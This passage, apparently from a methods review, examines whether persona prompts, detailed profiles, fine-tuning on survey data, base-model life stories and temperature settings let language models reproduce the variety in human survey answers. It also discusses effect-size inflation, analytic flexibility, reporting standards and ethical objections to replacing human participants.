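Still, the method works because simulated people change their answers when "strongly agree" is listed first instead of last, which would count as a flaw in a human respondent. It improves the totals for a population much as random sampling would, but doesn't make any simulated person's opinion more stable.

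## Do more detailed personas or further training restore the missing variety?

Shuffling the answer options makes simulated respondents disagree more, but it gives the model no new information about the people it is supposed to represent. Other remedies are meant to supply that information. The simplest change only how the prompt indicates a person's identity, while more demanding ones add a long personal profile or train the model on real people's answers.

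### Names and interview formats

Wang and colleagues replaced labels such as "a Black man" with eight names, each distinctive of one group in US census data. The names included Darnell Pierre and Ebony Washington for Black people and Connor Miller and Emily Miller for White people. They then checked whether each model's answers were closer to those of real group members or to outsiders' imitations.

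On questions about life in America and politics, using names often moved the models' answers for Black men and women partway towards what members of those groups say about themselves. Llama-2-Chat was an exception for Black men, and names helped less for White men and women. Names also can't show that someone is non-binary or has impaired vision, and the models' portrayals of these two groups were among those that most resembled outsiders' portrayals.

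The experiment compared the models' answers with people's answers, not with one another. A name could bring all 100 answers closer to those of real members and still leave them just as uniform, so the experiment doesn't show how names affect variety within a group.

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* also measures variety. It combines three ways of signalling identity with three prompt formats. The identity signal is a title and surname ("Ms. Hernandez"), a plain label ("a Hispanic woman") or a label with its category ("a person of gender 'female'"). The prompt either addresses the model directly, describes the persona in the third person, or opens with a short interview in which the persona states their race and gender. Five open models wrote self-descriptions and social media bios for 15 groups, and answered 100 survey questions as members of eight groups.

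To detect stereotyping, the researchers counted marked words, meaning words significantly more common in texts for one group than in texts for White or male personas. Names and interviews produced the fewest marked words in all five models, so they reduced the differences between groups. In one extreme case, 99 percent of OLMo 2 32B's self-descriptions were not in English when the prompt used a plain label and asked the model to think of a Hispanic person. With surnames or the interview format, almost all were in English. The researchers had no human texts for comparison and assumed that self-descriptions should not differ much by race or gender. The human texts that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues collected support that assumption.

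Names and interviews also made the texts within each group more varied, except in the two models that did worst overall, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. Part of the gain from names comes from the study's design. The researchers collected ten texts for each of ten surnames per group, whereas with a label they gave the model the same words 100 times. Ten different prompts would probably produce more variety than one even if names had no special advantage.

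On the survey questions, the interview format helped but using names did not. With a label, the best model, OLMo 2 7B, had an average distance from people's answers of 0.14 with a direct instruction and 0.12 with an interview. With surnames, the distance was 0.14 in every format.

The much larger Llama 3.3 70B did worse than random answers, which had a distance of 0.25. It was good at identifying the majority opinion, but in 88 percent of cases it gave a single option a probability above 0.999. Raising the temperature to 2 would reduce a probability of 0.999 only to about 0.97. A larger model can therefore be better at identifying a group's typical answer and still flatten the group more.

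Names can also produce the wrong persona. Some surnames common among Black Americans led to French personas, such as a "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" from Paris.

### Star signs and random personas

Some researchers use demographic personas only to collect a wide range of ideas, for instance to find possible harms of a new product. Wang and colleagues call this range "coverage", meaning the number of answers with distinct content.

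Covering the full range of views in a population is a different goal from matching how common each view is. Suppose 90 percent of a group want a human therapist, 9 percent would accept a chatbot and 1 percent would prefer one. A sample with equal numbers of all three would be ideal for a designer who wants to hear every view, but as an estimate of the group's opinion it would overstate the rarest view by a factor of 33.

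To test whether coverage requires demographic labels, the researchers asked models three questions, including what harms might come from an app that lets people rent personalities. They used personas based on demographic groups, political leanings, Myers-Briggs types and star signs, as well as random personas of at least five sentences. For each type, they collected 99 answers, 33 from each of three personas. They also asked the questions without any persona.

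Every model reached its highest coverage without demographic labels. Random personas usually did best in three of the four models, and star signs and personality types did well in Wizard Vicuna Uncensored. Asking without a persona tended to give the lowest coverage. Random personas' lead is partly superficial, because the answers often repeated details from the persona, which raises the embedding-based measure.

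Adding a star sign to a persona widens the range of answers because it changes the context, although nobody expects a star sign to determine what a person thinks about renting personalities. Such details would add variety within a simulated group, but not necessarily the disagreements among the group's real members. They also contain no information about the differences between groups. Wang and colleagues still prefer such details when coverage is the only aim, because using them avoids presenting race or gender as a source of fixed differences between people.

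### Detailed profiles of real people

A long profile of one real person should in principle do better than a random persona. Simulated members of a group would then differ because the real members do, and the differences would last from one question to the next. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tested this idea on four public datasets, mostly with predictions that earlier researchers had released:

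- Twin-2K-500, in which 2,058 people answered more than 500 questions about themselves, some of them twice;
- the Megastudy, in which people from the same pool took part in 19 new studies;
- SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments;
- the 2016 American National Election Study (ANES), with the GPT-3 predictions of Argyle and colleagues.

The analysis splits each answer into two parts:

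answer = average answer to the question + the person's deviation from that average.

Predicting the average answer for everyone can look fairly accurate even though it ignores who the people are. If the average answer to a question is 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, and two people answer 50 and 90, predicting 70 for both misses each answer by 20 points. Ahn and colleagues therefore compared each model with a baseline that always predicts the average of other people's answers to the question. They also subtracted the human average from both the predictions and the real answers, and calculated how much of the variance in people's deviations the predictions explain.

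| Dataset and model | Spread relative to people | Model's accuracy | Baseline's accuracy | Deviations explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy, GPT-4.1 | 0.63 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.58 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| SocSci210, trained Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.49 | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |
| ANES, GPT-3 | 0.99 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |

The spread is the median ratio of the model's standard deviation to the human standard deviation. The lowest ratio was 0.49, or about 24 percent of the human variance, and it excludes 28 questions on which the model gave the same answer for everyone. The ratio was this low even though the model was trained on human answers from 170 of the experiments and tested on the other 40. GPT-3, a base model, nearly matched the human spread, but on only four questions.

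In all four datasets, the baseline was more accurate than the model. Ahn and colleagues conclude that the models mostly predict each question's average and add little information about the person. But they do add some. When the researchers reassigned each Megastudy participant's predictions to someone else, the share of deviations explained fell from 4.4 percent to practically zero.

Random error in people's answers can't account for the rest. In Twin-2K-500, people answered the same questions again about four weeks later, and 61 percent of the variance in their deviations was stable. Of those 61 percentage points, 6 came from people's general tendency to give higher or lower answers, and 55 came from their reactions to particular questions, such as liking jazz more than most people do but cilantro less. The model recovered about 10 percent of this question-specific part, while people's own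 earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 percent.

Longer profiles helped, but not much. At a temperature of 0, GPT-4.1's answers explained 0.1 percent of the deviations in the Megastudy without a persona, 2.2 percent with demographics and 4.4 percent with the full profile, which was about 17 times as long as the demographic one. With the full profile at the default temperature, the share fell to about 3 percent, because random draws are unrelated to the person.

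The profiles contained more useful information than the models used. A simple regression on the same records explained 9 percent of the deviations in the Megastudy and 15 percent in Twin-2K-500. However, the regression had an advantage because it was fitted to other people's answers to each question.

### When interviews and past answers help

Other researchers report much better results with rich profiles. Ahn and colleagues describe work by Park and others, who simulated about 1,000 people from two-hour interviews and other self-reports. On the General Social Survey, the simulations reproduced people's answers 85 percent as accurately as the people themselves did when asked again two weeks later.

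Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers score the simulations. In Twin-2K-500, the model's accuracy was 89 percent of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers. Predicting the average answer to each question for everyone reached 93 percent. The interview study used different questions, so this doesn't refute its result, but its figure of 85 percent cannot by itself show that interviews capture individuals. Of the 52 studies Ahn and colleagues reviewed that applied simulated respondents and reported favourable results, only six scored predictions person by person across several questions, and none of those six compared its model with question averages.

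Results also depend on how closely the profile relates to the question. On Twin-2K-500 participants' own support for ten policies, the model recovered about 24 percent of the stable, question-specific differences between people. On 29 questions about other matters, it recovered less than 1 percent, although people differed almost as much. Ahn and colleagues also cite a 2024 market-research study by Kim and others, in which the simulated distributions came close to the human ones only if the model had seen the person's answers to related questions in the same survey.

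This helps explain why interviews about exercise made two models' answers on that topic more varied, while responses generated from the personality questionnaire in Lee and Wang's study barely matched individuals on a decision-making scale.

A detailed profile can therefore add lasting variety within a group, mainly on questions closely related to what the profile contains. Its effect on differences between groups is less predictable, and models given Suchecki and Florès's detailed personas exaggerated those differences.

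### Training on group answers

Survey data link every answer to a group, which ordinary training text does not. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, used 3,229 questions from Pew surveys and the answers of 22 American groups, such as people living in the South. They trained a base model to reproduce, for each group and question, the share of people who chose each option. The loss was the KL divergence between the model's probabilities for the options and the group's actual shares. To save computing power, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original model unchanged.

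They then tested the models on about 500 other Pew questions and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The table shows the average distance from people's answers, first with the best prompt and then after training.

| Model | Pew: best prompt | Pew: trained | General Social Survey: best prompt | General Social Survey: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
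| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

Llama 2 7B with a prompt was hardly better than an even split among the options, which has a distance from people's answers of 0.178 on the Pew questions and 0.208 on the others. The trained models were much better, so training did more than spread their answers out. Suh and colleagues report that training reduced the distance on the Pew questions by 32 to 46 percent, although the averages in the table imply 32 to 40 percent. The trained models were still about three times as far from people's answers as a second sample of people would be.

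The improvement extended to groups missing from the training data. Llama 2 7B's training data included no answers broken down by age group, yet training closed about 45 percent of the gap between prompting and a second human sample for these groups. The average for the 22 groups in the training data was 47 percent.

Training also made the differences between groups more realistic. People with similar levels of education give more similar answers. Llama 2 7B did not reproduce this pattern before the further training, but afterward it did so across six levels of education, although it had seen only two of them in training. Suh and colleagues did not measure variety within groups separately. Skobelev and colleagues did, and found that after similar training, two simulated members of a group agreed about as often as two real members.

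The main drawback is the amount of data needed. Training on a quarter of the data produced 72 to 78 percent of the improvement, but further gains came slowly. Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral 7B would need 25 times as much data, or roughly 80,000 questions, to reduce its distance on the Pew questions to 0.07.

A small amount of training can improve the match for some groups while leaving others badly matched. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained the Polish model Bielik on fewer than 1,200 examples for the five personas it matched worst. The training took less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor. All five improved, and the average error fell by 16.8 percent. But the worst-matched personas after training were all elderly Chinese people, whereas before training they had all been Americans.

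Researchers can also train a model on part of a survey to estimate the full results. According to *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025), this is most useful when real answers are limited but not extremely scarce. With a large enough sample, the model adds little information beyond the answers themselves.

### Training on individual answers

Training a model on individuals' answers could in principle also capture how one person's answers to different questions are related, information that group percentages leave out. This training does make the model's answers more varied, but they often don't match those of the specific people it is meant to simulate.

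Bafna and colleagues trained two versions of their model on earlier rounds of the Baltimore survey. The average variance rose from 0.06 to 0.09, close to the human variance of 0.10. The models also became better at predicting which questions divide people, with the correlation between the rankings rising from 0.31 to about 0.44. But a statistical test found differences between the simulated and human distributions on at least 21 of the 22 questions. Some of these differences may be small, because with more than a thousand answers on each side, the test can detect a gap of about 6 percentage points.

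In the Megastudy, training GPT-4.1 on people's earlier answers raised the spread of its answers from 63 to 93 percent of the human level. But Ahn and colleagues found that the trained model captured less than half as much of how people differed on specific questions as the untrained model did. The typical error in its average answer to a question also rose from 9 to 20 points on the 100-point scale. The model made these predictions at a temperature of 0, so the extra spread did not come from random sampling. Its answers differed more between personas, but they were usually wrong.

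The improvement for individuals did not carry over to new topics, unlike the improvement in group answers. A version of Qwen trained directly on the answers in SocSci210 explained 7.6 percent of people's deviations in the experiments it had trained on, but only 0.7 percent in new ones. GPT-4o mini, which had no such training, explained 1.8 percent in the new experiments.

A model trained on survey data can still give the same answer for everyone while its accuracy looks good. On Ziaei's question about domestic violence, the survey-trained Tulu model answered "never" for every respondent and was right 79 percent of the time. GPT-4o, which had no survey training, also answered "never" for everyone, so its accuracy was the same. Both models missed the 21 percent of respondents who gave other answers.

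### Life stories for base models

Kang argues that much of the reported failure of simulated respondents comes from asking aligned models to play a role. A base model has learned from hundreds of millions of writers and needs only enough context to continue as one of them. Kang's method, called Anthology, supplies that context in three steps:

1. A base model answers an open question such as "Tell me about yourself" many times, and each answer becomes the life story of an imaginary person.
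2. The researchers estimate the probable age, gender and other attributes of each story's narrator.
3. They match the stories to real survey participants, and the base model answers the survey as a continuation of the matching story.

The score for a match is the product of the probabilities that the narrator shares each of the real person's attributes. If the narrator is a woman with probability 0.9 and has a degree with probability 0.5, the score for a real woman with a degree is 0.45. Researchers can give each participant the story with the highest score, or use every story at most once and maximise the total score. The second option preserves variety better, because the first can give the same story to many similar people.

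On Pew surveys, base models given life stories matched people's answers more closely than other persona methods, including for under-represented groups. Their answers were also more consistent. Kang later used longer, interview-style stories and used an aligned model to filter out inconsistent ones. The simulated respondents reproduced several differences between Democrats and Republicans, including exaggerated beliefs about how the other party sees their own.

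Life stories can therefore change variation both within and between groups. Different stories give members of the same group lasting differences, and matching the stories to real participants gives each group its own mix. The method requires a base model, so ordinary chat assistants can't be used, and it takes more work than a one-line persona because thousands of stories have to be generated.

A base model is not enough by itself. The models that Suh and colleagues tested without further training were also base models, and with short demographic prompts some did barely better than an even split across the answers.

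## For which uses is a higher temperature good enough?

Raising the temperature is enough for some uses, and it only requires changing one number, at least on models that still accept the setting. The alternatives, such as detailed profiles, life stories and further training, all require data about real people, a base model or a good deal of work.

Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026), in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, distinguish two kinds of study. Exploratory studies use a model to generate hypotheses or check the wording of questions. Other studies use a model to replace a human sample or to forecast how a population will respond to a policy. Kutzner and colleagues complain that researchers often cite success at exploration as evidence for forecasting. For temperature, it is useful to divide the uses more finely, by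 which property of the answers matters.

| What the researcher needs | Effect of raising the temperature above 1 |
|---|---|
| A range of ideas | Helps while the text stays coherent |
| A group's average | Does not help, and can distort the average |
| A group's spread on one question | Can help, if there are human answers to tune it on |
| The gap between groups | Usually shrinks the gap, even if it was already too small |
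| A faithful voice for a group | Does not help |

### Ideas, averages, spreads and gaps

Brainstorming is the easiest case, because someone reads the answers and discards the bad ones. If a higher temperature makes a model mention a certain risk of a new product in 3 percent of its answers instead of 1 percent, the chance that 100 answers include it rises from 63 to 95 percent. Checking a questionnaire is similar. In *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), researchers read a model's reasoning to see whether personas from different demographic groups interpret a question as intended. Real people answer the question later, so a mistake at this stage does little harm.

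Estimating a group's average does not require more varied answers. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports that across the 164 outcomes of the Megastudy, GPT-4.1's averages missed people's by 0.35 standard deviations, even with full personal profiles. In these units, the average of n randomly chosen people has an expected squared error of 1/n. Since 0.35² is about 0.12, asking eight people would be about as accurate, or ten by the paper's rougher estimate. The random variation added by a higher temperature cancels out over many simulated respondents, but answers also drift towards the middle of the scale. A higher temperature therefore corrects an error in the average only if that drift happens to be in the right direction.

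Human data can correct the average. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe statistical calibration, which combines a small human sample with a large simulated one. In its simplest form,

estimate = average simulated answer + average of (real answer − simulated answer),

where the second average covers only the people who answered. The benefit depends on r, the correlation between real and simulated answers. With the best weighting and unlimited simulated answers, n people are worth n / (1 − r²) people. If r is 0.20, the average in the Megastudy, 1,000 people are worth about 1,040. A higher temperature adds noise, which lowers r and reduces even this small gain.

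More variety does not always make a group's spread more accurate. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) simulated respondents to a survey on AI in the 27 EU countries. The table covers general attitudes to AI, on a scale from 1 to 4. The spread and the education differences are given as ratios to people's, so the ideal for both is 1.

| Model | Spread | Differences between education groups | Typical error for one person |
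|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.54 | 1.06 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.78 | 1.49 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.85 | 1.80 | 0.60 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.33 | 3.36 | 0.79 |

Models with more varied answers exaggerated the differences between education groups more and made larger errors for individuals. Someone checking only for flattening might have chosen Grok, the least accurate of the four models. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5. The results changed little when they repeated the simulation at 0.2 and 1.0 with every model except Claude, which cost too much to rerun.

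The total spread can also look nearly right because a model exaggerates the differences between profiles, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did in the study by Suchecki and Florès. So tuning the temperature to match a human spread is good enough only if the spread on that question is all the researcher needs.

Gaps between groups are even harder to correct, because one model can make opposite errors on the same question. On workplace uses of AI, such as monitoring staff, all four models in the European study understated differences between age groups, at 0.52 to 0.61 times their real size, and overstated differences between education groups, at 1.3 to 2.8 times. A higher temperature would usually shrink both, making the comparison by education more accurate and the comparison by age less accurate.

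Random sampling can also make groups appear to differ when they don't. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), an audit of AI housing recommendations, sets a rule in advance to guard against this. If results vary more across repeated runs of the same prompt than across identities, the audit does not report the difference between identities as systematic bias, even if it is statistically significant.

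### How a narrow spread inflates an effect

Experiments compare groups too, for example people who did and did not see a message. Researchers often express the effect as Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. If a model gets the difference right but its answers vary too little, d is too large.

Suppose the true effect size, d, is 0.3. As a rule of thumb, a study needs 16/d² people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 percent significance level. The table shows what a researcher would conclude from simulated answers. The ratio of 0.49 comes from the survey-trained Qwen model, and *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* reports an average of 0.24 for its slower method.

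| Spread relative to people | Apparent effect | Apparent number needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 178 |
| 0.49 | 0.61 | 43 |
| 0.24 | 1.25 | 10 |

A researcher who trusted the middle row and recruited 43 real people per group would have only about a 28 percent chance of detecting the effect. They would probably miss it and wrongly conclude that the message does not work.

A higher temperature widens the spread, which would solve this problem on its own, but it usually also moves the averages closer together. If it restored the human spread but shrank the difference between the averages by 30 percent, as a temperature of 2 did to the gap in the two-persona example, d would be 0.21 and the apparent number needed would be 363.

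Models often get the difference itself wrong too. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports that models can recover the direction of an effect, but can't reliably recover its size or how much it varies across groups. Cui and others, cited by Hullman and colleagues, had models repeat 156 experiments. The models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects, but also gave significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that were not significant among people. If both figures applied to the same model, a significant result from it would be almost no evidence that people would show the effect.

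Wang and colleagues add that researchers can easily inflate statistical power by simulating more respondents. With about 17,800 simulated respondents per group, even an effect of 0.03 has an 80 percent chance of being significant. But a larger sample does not reduce the model's errors, which the calculation treats as facts about people.

Choosing settings that make the answers look realistic may not help either. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, simulated 59,508 participants in an experiment that tested 11 climate interventions in 62 countries. They selected the prompt that best predicted individual answers in the control group, where people had seen no intervention. In eight of nine combinations of model and outcome, the estimated effects were less accurate with that prompt than with the original one. Li and Ji selected prompts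 rather than temperatures, but tuning a temperature on a control group would rely on the same kind of evidence.

### When a group's own voice matters

Wang and colleagues identify four reasons for using a demographic persona:

- the answer is contingent on identity, as when a survey asks what it is like to be a woman in the technology industry;
- identity is relevant to the answer, as with political opinions or workplace harassment;
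- the task calls for a subjective judgement that identity may influence, such as whether a message is toxic;
- the researcher wants coverage, or a wide range of ideas.

Wang and colleagues consider replacing people with models most serious when the answer depends on identity, because who is speaking then partly determines what is true. A blind woman's account of crossing a road is evidence about blind people's lives even if it is unusual. A model's accounts are not evidence of that kind, however varied a higher temperature makes them. Wang and colleagues expect less harm for subjective judgements, since personas made little difference in those tasks, and think simulation may be acceptable there, for example to label a dataset that would cost too much to label by hand. Coverage is easier to justify because its purpose is usually to add to people's answers rather than replace them.

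The moral argument against flattening also depends on history. Flattening does the most harm to groups that others have long portrayed as one-dimensional, such as Black people, because it repeats an existing distortion. It can also hide differences within a group. If every simulated woman describes the same experience, a reader can't learn how Black women's lives differ from White women's.

Wang and colleagues link misportrayal to a history of outsiders speaking for others. Some researchers have studied blindness by blindfolding sighted people instead of involving blind people. Relatives and carers speaking for autistic people have pressed for medical treatment, while autistic people's own wish for accommodations and less stigma received less attention. These relatives may know autistic people well and still have different priorities. Wang and colleagues therefore give lived experience an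 authority that an outsider's description lacks.

Better models could weaken the part of this argument that concerns accuracy. *Large Language Models Cannot Replace Human Participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024), an early workshop version of the work, called models "doomed" to misportray and flatten groups. The full paper is more cautious and makes no claim about models trained on text linked to its writers' identities. Training on survey answers has since reduced flattening considerably.

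The rest of the argument applies even if the model is perfectly accurate. If a model could predict every vote, cancelling the election would still take a decision away from the voters. Wang and colleagues cite Geddes's warning that easy prediction will make letting people decide for themselves seem increasingly wasteful. Better statistics can show that a model is able to replace people in a study, but they can't settle whether it should.

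The scope of this objection is debatable. An election gives people power, whereas a test of two button colours mainly gives a company information, and nobody loses much if a model takes part instead. The objection is much stronger when the answers will shape a policy or service that the group depends on. Human samples also leave people out. Wang and colleagues note that 37 percent of the world's population has never used the internet, and an online survey would miss all of them.

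### Pilots, costs and distress

Wang and colleagues accept that simulation can be justified when it supplements people's answers, when a study would otherwise cost too much, or when taking part could expose people to distressing material.

The case is strongest for pilot tests. For example, simulated answers may reveal a confusing question in a survey on workplace harassment before it upsets people for no benefit. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) advises psychologists not to use models as participants but accepts them for pilot tests and brainstorming. Kuric and colleagues advise designers not to use models for feedback on opinions and attitudes, partly because simulated preferences can make all the options look equally good.

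Cost is a weaker justification. A wrong answer about a group can do more harm than an admitted gap in knowledge, so an imperfect simulation is not always better than not studying the group at all. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Jamie Cummins points out that models are least likely to be accurate for people who are rare in their training data, and that these are often the people researchers find hardest to reach. Researchers would also need answers from some of these people to check the simulation.

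In a pilot study, a moderately higher temperature does little harm and may reveal a few more problems, but it doesn't justify skipping the human study afterwards.

### A setting that can change the result

A researcher who can choose the temperature can influence the result, knowingly or not. Cummins calls this analytic flexibility. He simulated 85 real people who had completed two questionnaires, one on whether people get what they deserve and one on gut feelings towards Black and White Americans. He used 252 combinations of model, temperature or reasoning effort, personal details and way of presenting the questions. The correlation between the questionnaires was 0.26 among the real people, but ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 across the simulations.

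The most accurate simulation used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1. The table shows what happened when only the temperature changed.

| Answers from | Correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, temperature 0 | 0.17 |
| GPT-3.5, temperature 0.5 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5, temperature 1 | 0.24 |
| GPT-3.5, temperature 1.5 | −0.18 |
| People | 0.26 |

Depending on the setting, a researcher could report a positive link, no link or a negative one. Some of this variation is chance, since a correlation from 85 respondents has a standard error of about 0.11, but a researcher who ran the simulation once would have no way to tell. Agreeing on one temperature for all studies would not solve this, because the simulations at a temperature of 0 covered the entire range of correlations, from −0.40 to 0.78.

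Cummins also repeated the third study of Argyle and colleagues with 66 combinations of settings. The original had reproduced the pattern of associations among survey answers with a correlation of 0.72. In the 53 combinations that gave enough usable answers, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. The highest correlation came from GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1.5 with full personal details. With the questionnaires, the same model, temperature and level of detail had done worse than about three quarters of the alternatives.

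As a remedy, Cummins proposes choosing the settings on one part of the human data and testing them on another, which requires a large enough sample. With the 85 people, the settings that looked best on one half differed from the correlation in that half by only 0.003, but from the correlation in the other half by 0.38. With the 500 people in the repeated study, the match fell only from 0.88 to 0.80.

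### What a careful user reports

Other researchers can judge a temperature setting only if they know what the model received and how its answers were processed. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) calls for the exact model version, the date and the full configuration, and for a justification wherever a model replaces people. For simulated respondents, this includes the persona prompts, top-p, the reasoning setting and whether the model applied the requested temperature. Cummins recommends preregistering the settings and showing the results for all reasonable alternatives.

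Repeated runs show how much of a result is random. A report should state the number of runs and give the variation between runs separately from the variation between personas.

Studies should also report invalid answers, since these become more common at high temperatures. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* reports the share of runs with valid answers to every part of an experiment. In Cummins's second study, the number of simulated people with complete answers ranged from 6 to 500, even among the combinations he could analyse. If a model fails more often for some personas than for others, dropping its invalid answers changes the mix of personas in the sample.

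Finally, the report needs a comparison with people. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) says this should cover the variability of answers as well as their averages. Kutzner and colleagues recommend separate tests of the average, the spread, the stability of answers and the links between them, for each subgroup, with the acceptable error fixed beforehand. A simulation can fail these tests by being too consistent as well as by being too inconsistent. People's answers depend on context, such as the order of questions. When a survey asked about life satisfaction in general and in one specific area, the correlation between the answers was 0.32 in one order and 0.67 in the other. Simulated respondents who ignored the order would be too consistent.

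Agreement with survey answers is not enough for forecasting what people will do. In Li and Ji's data, belief in climate change correlated with taking action at only 0.11 among real people, but at 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's answers.
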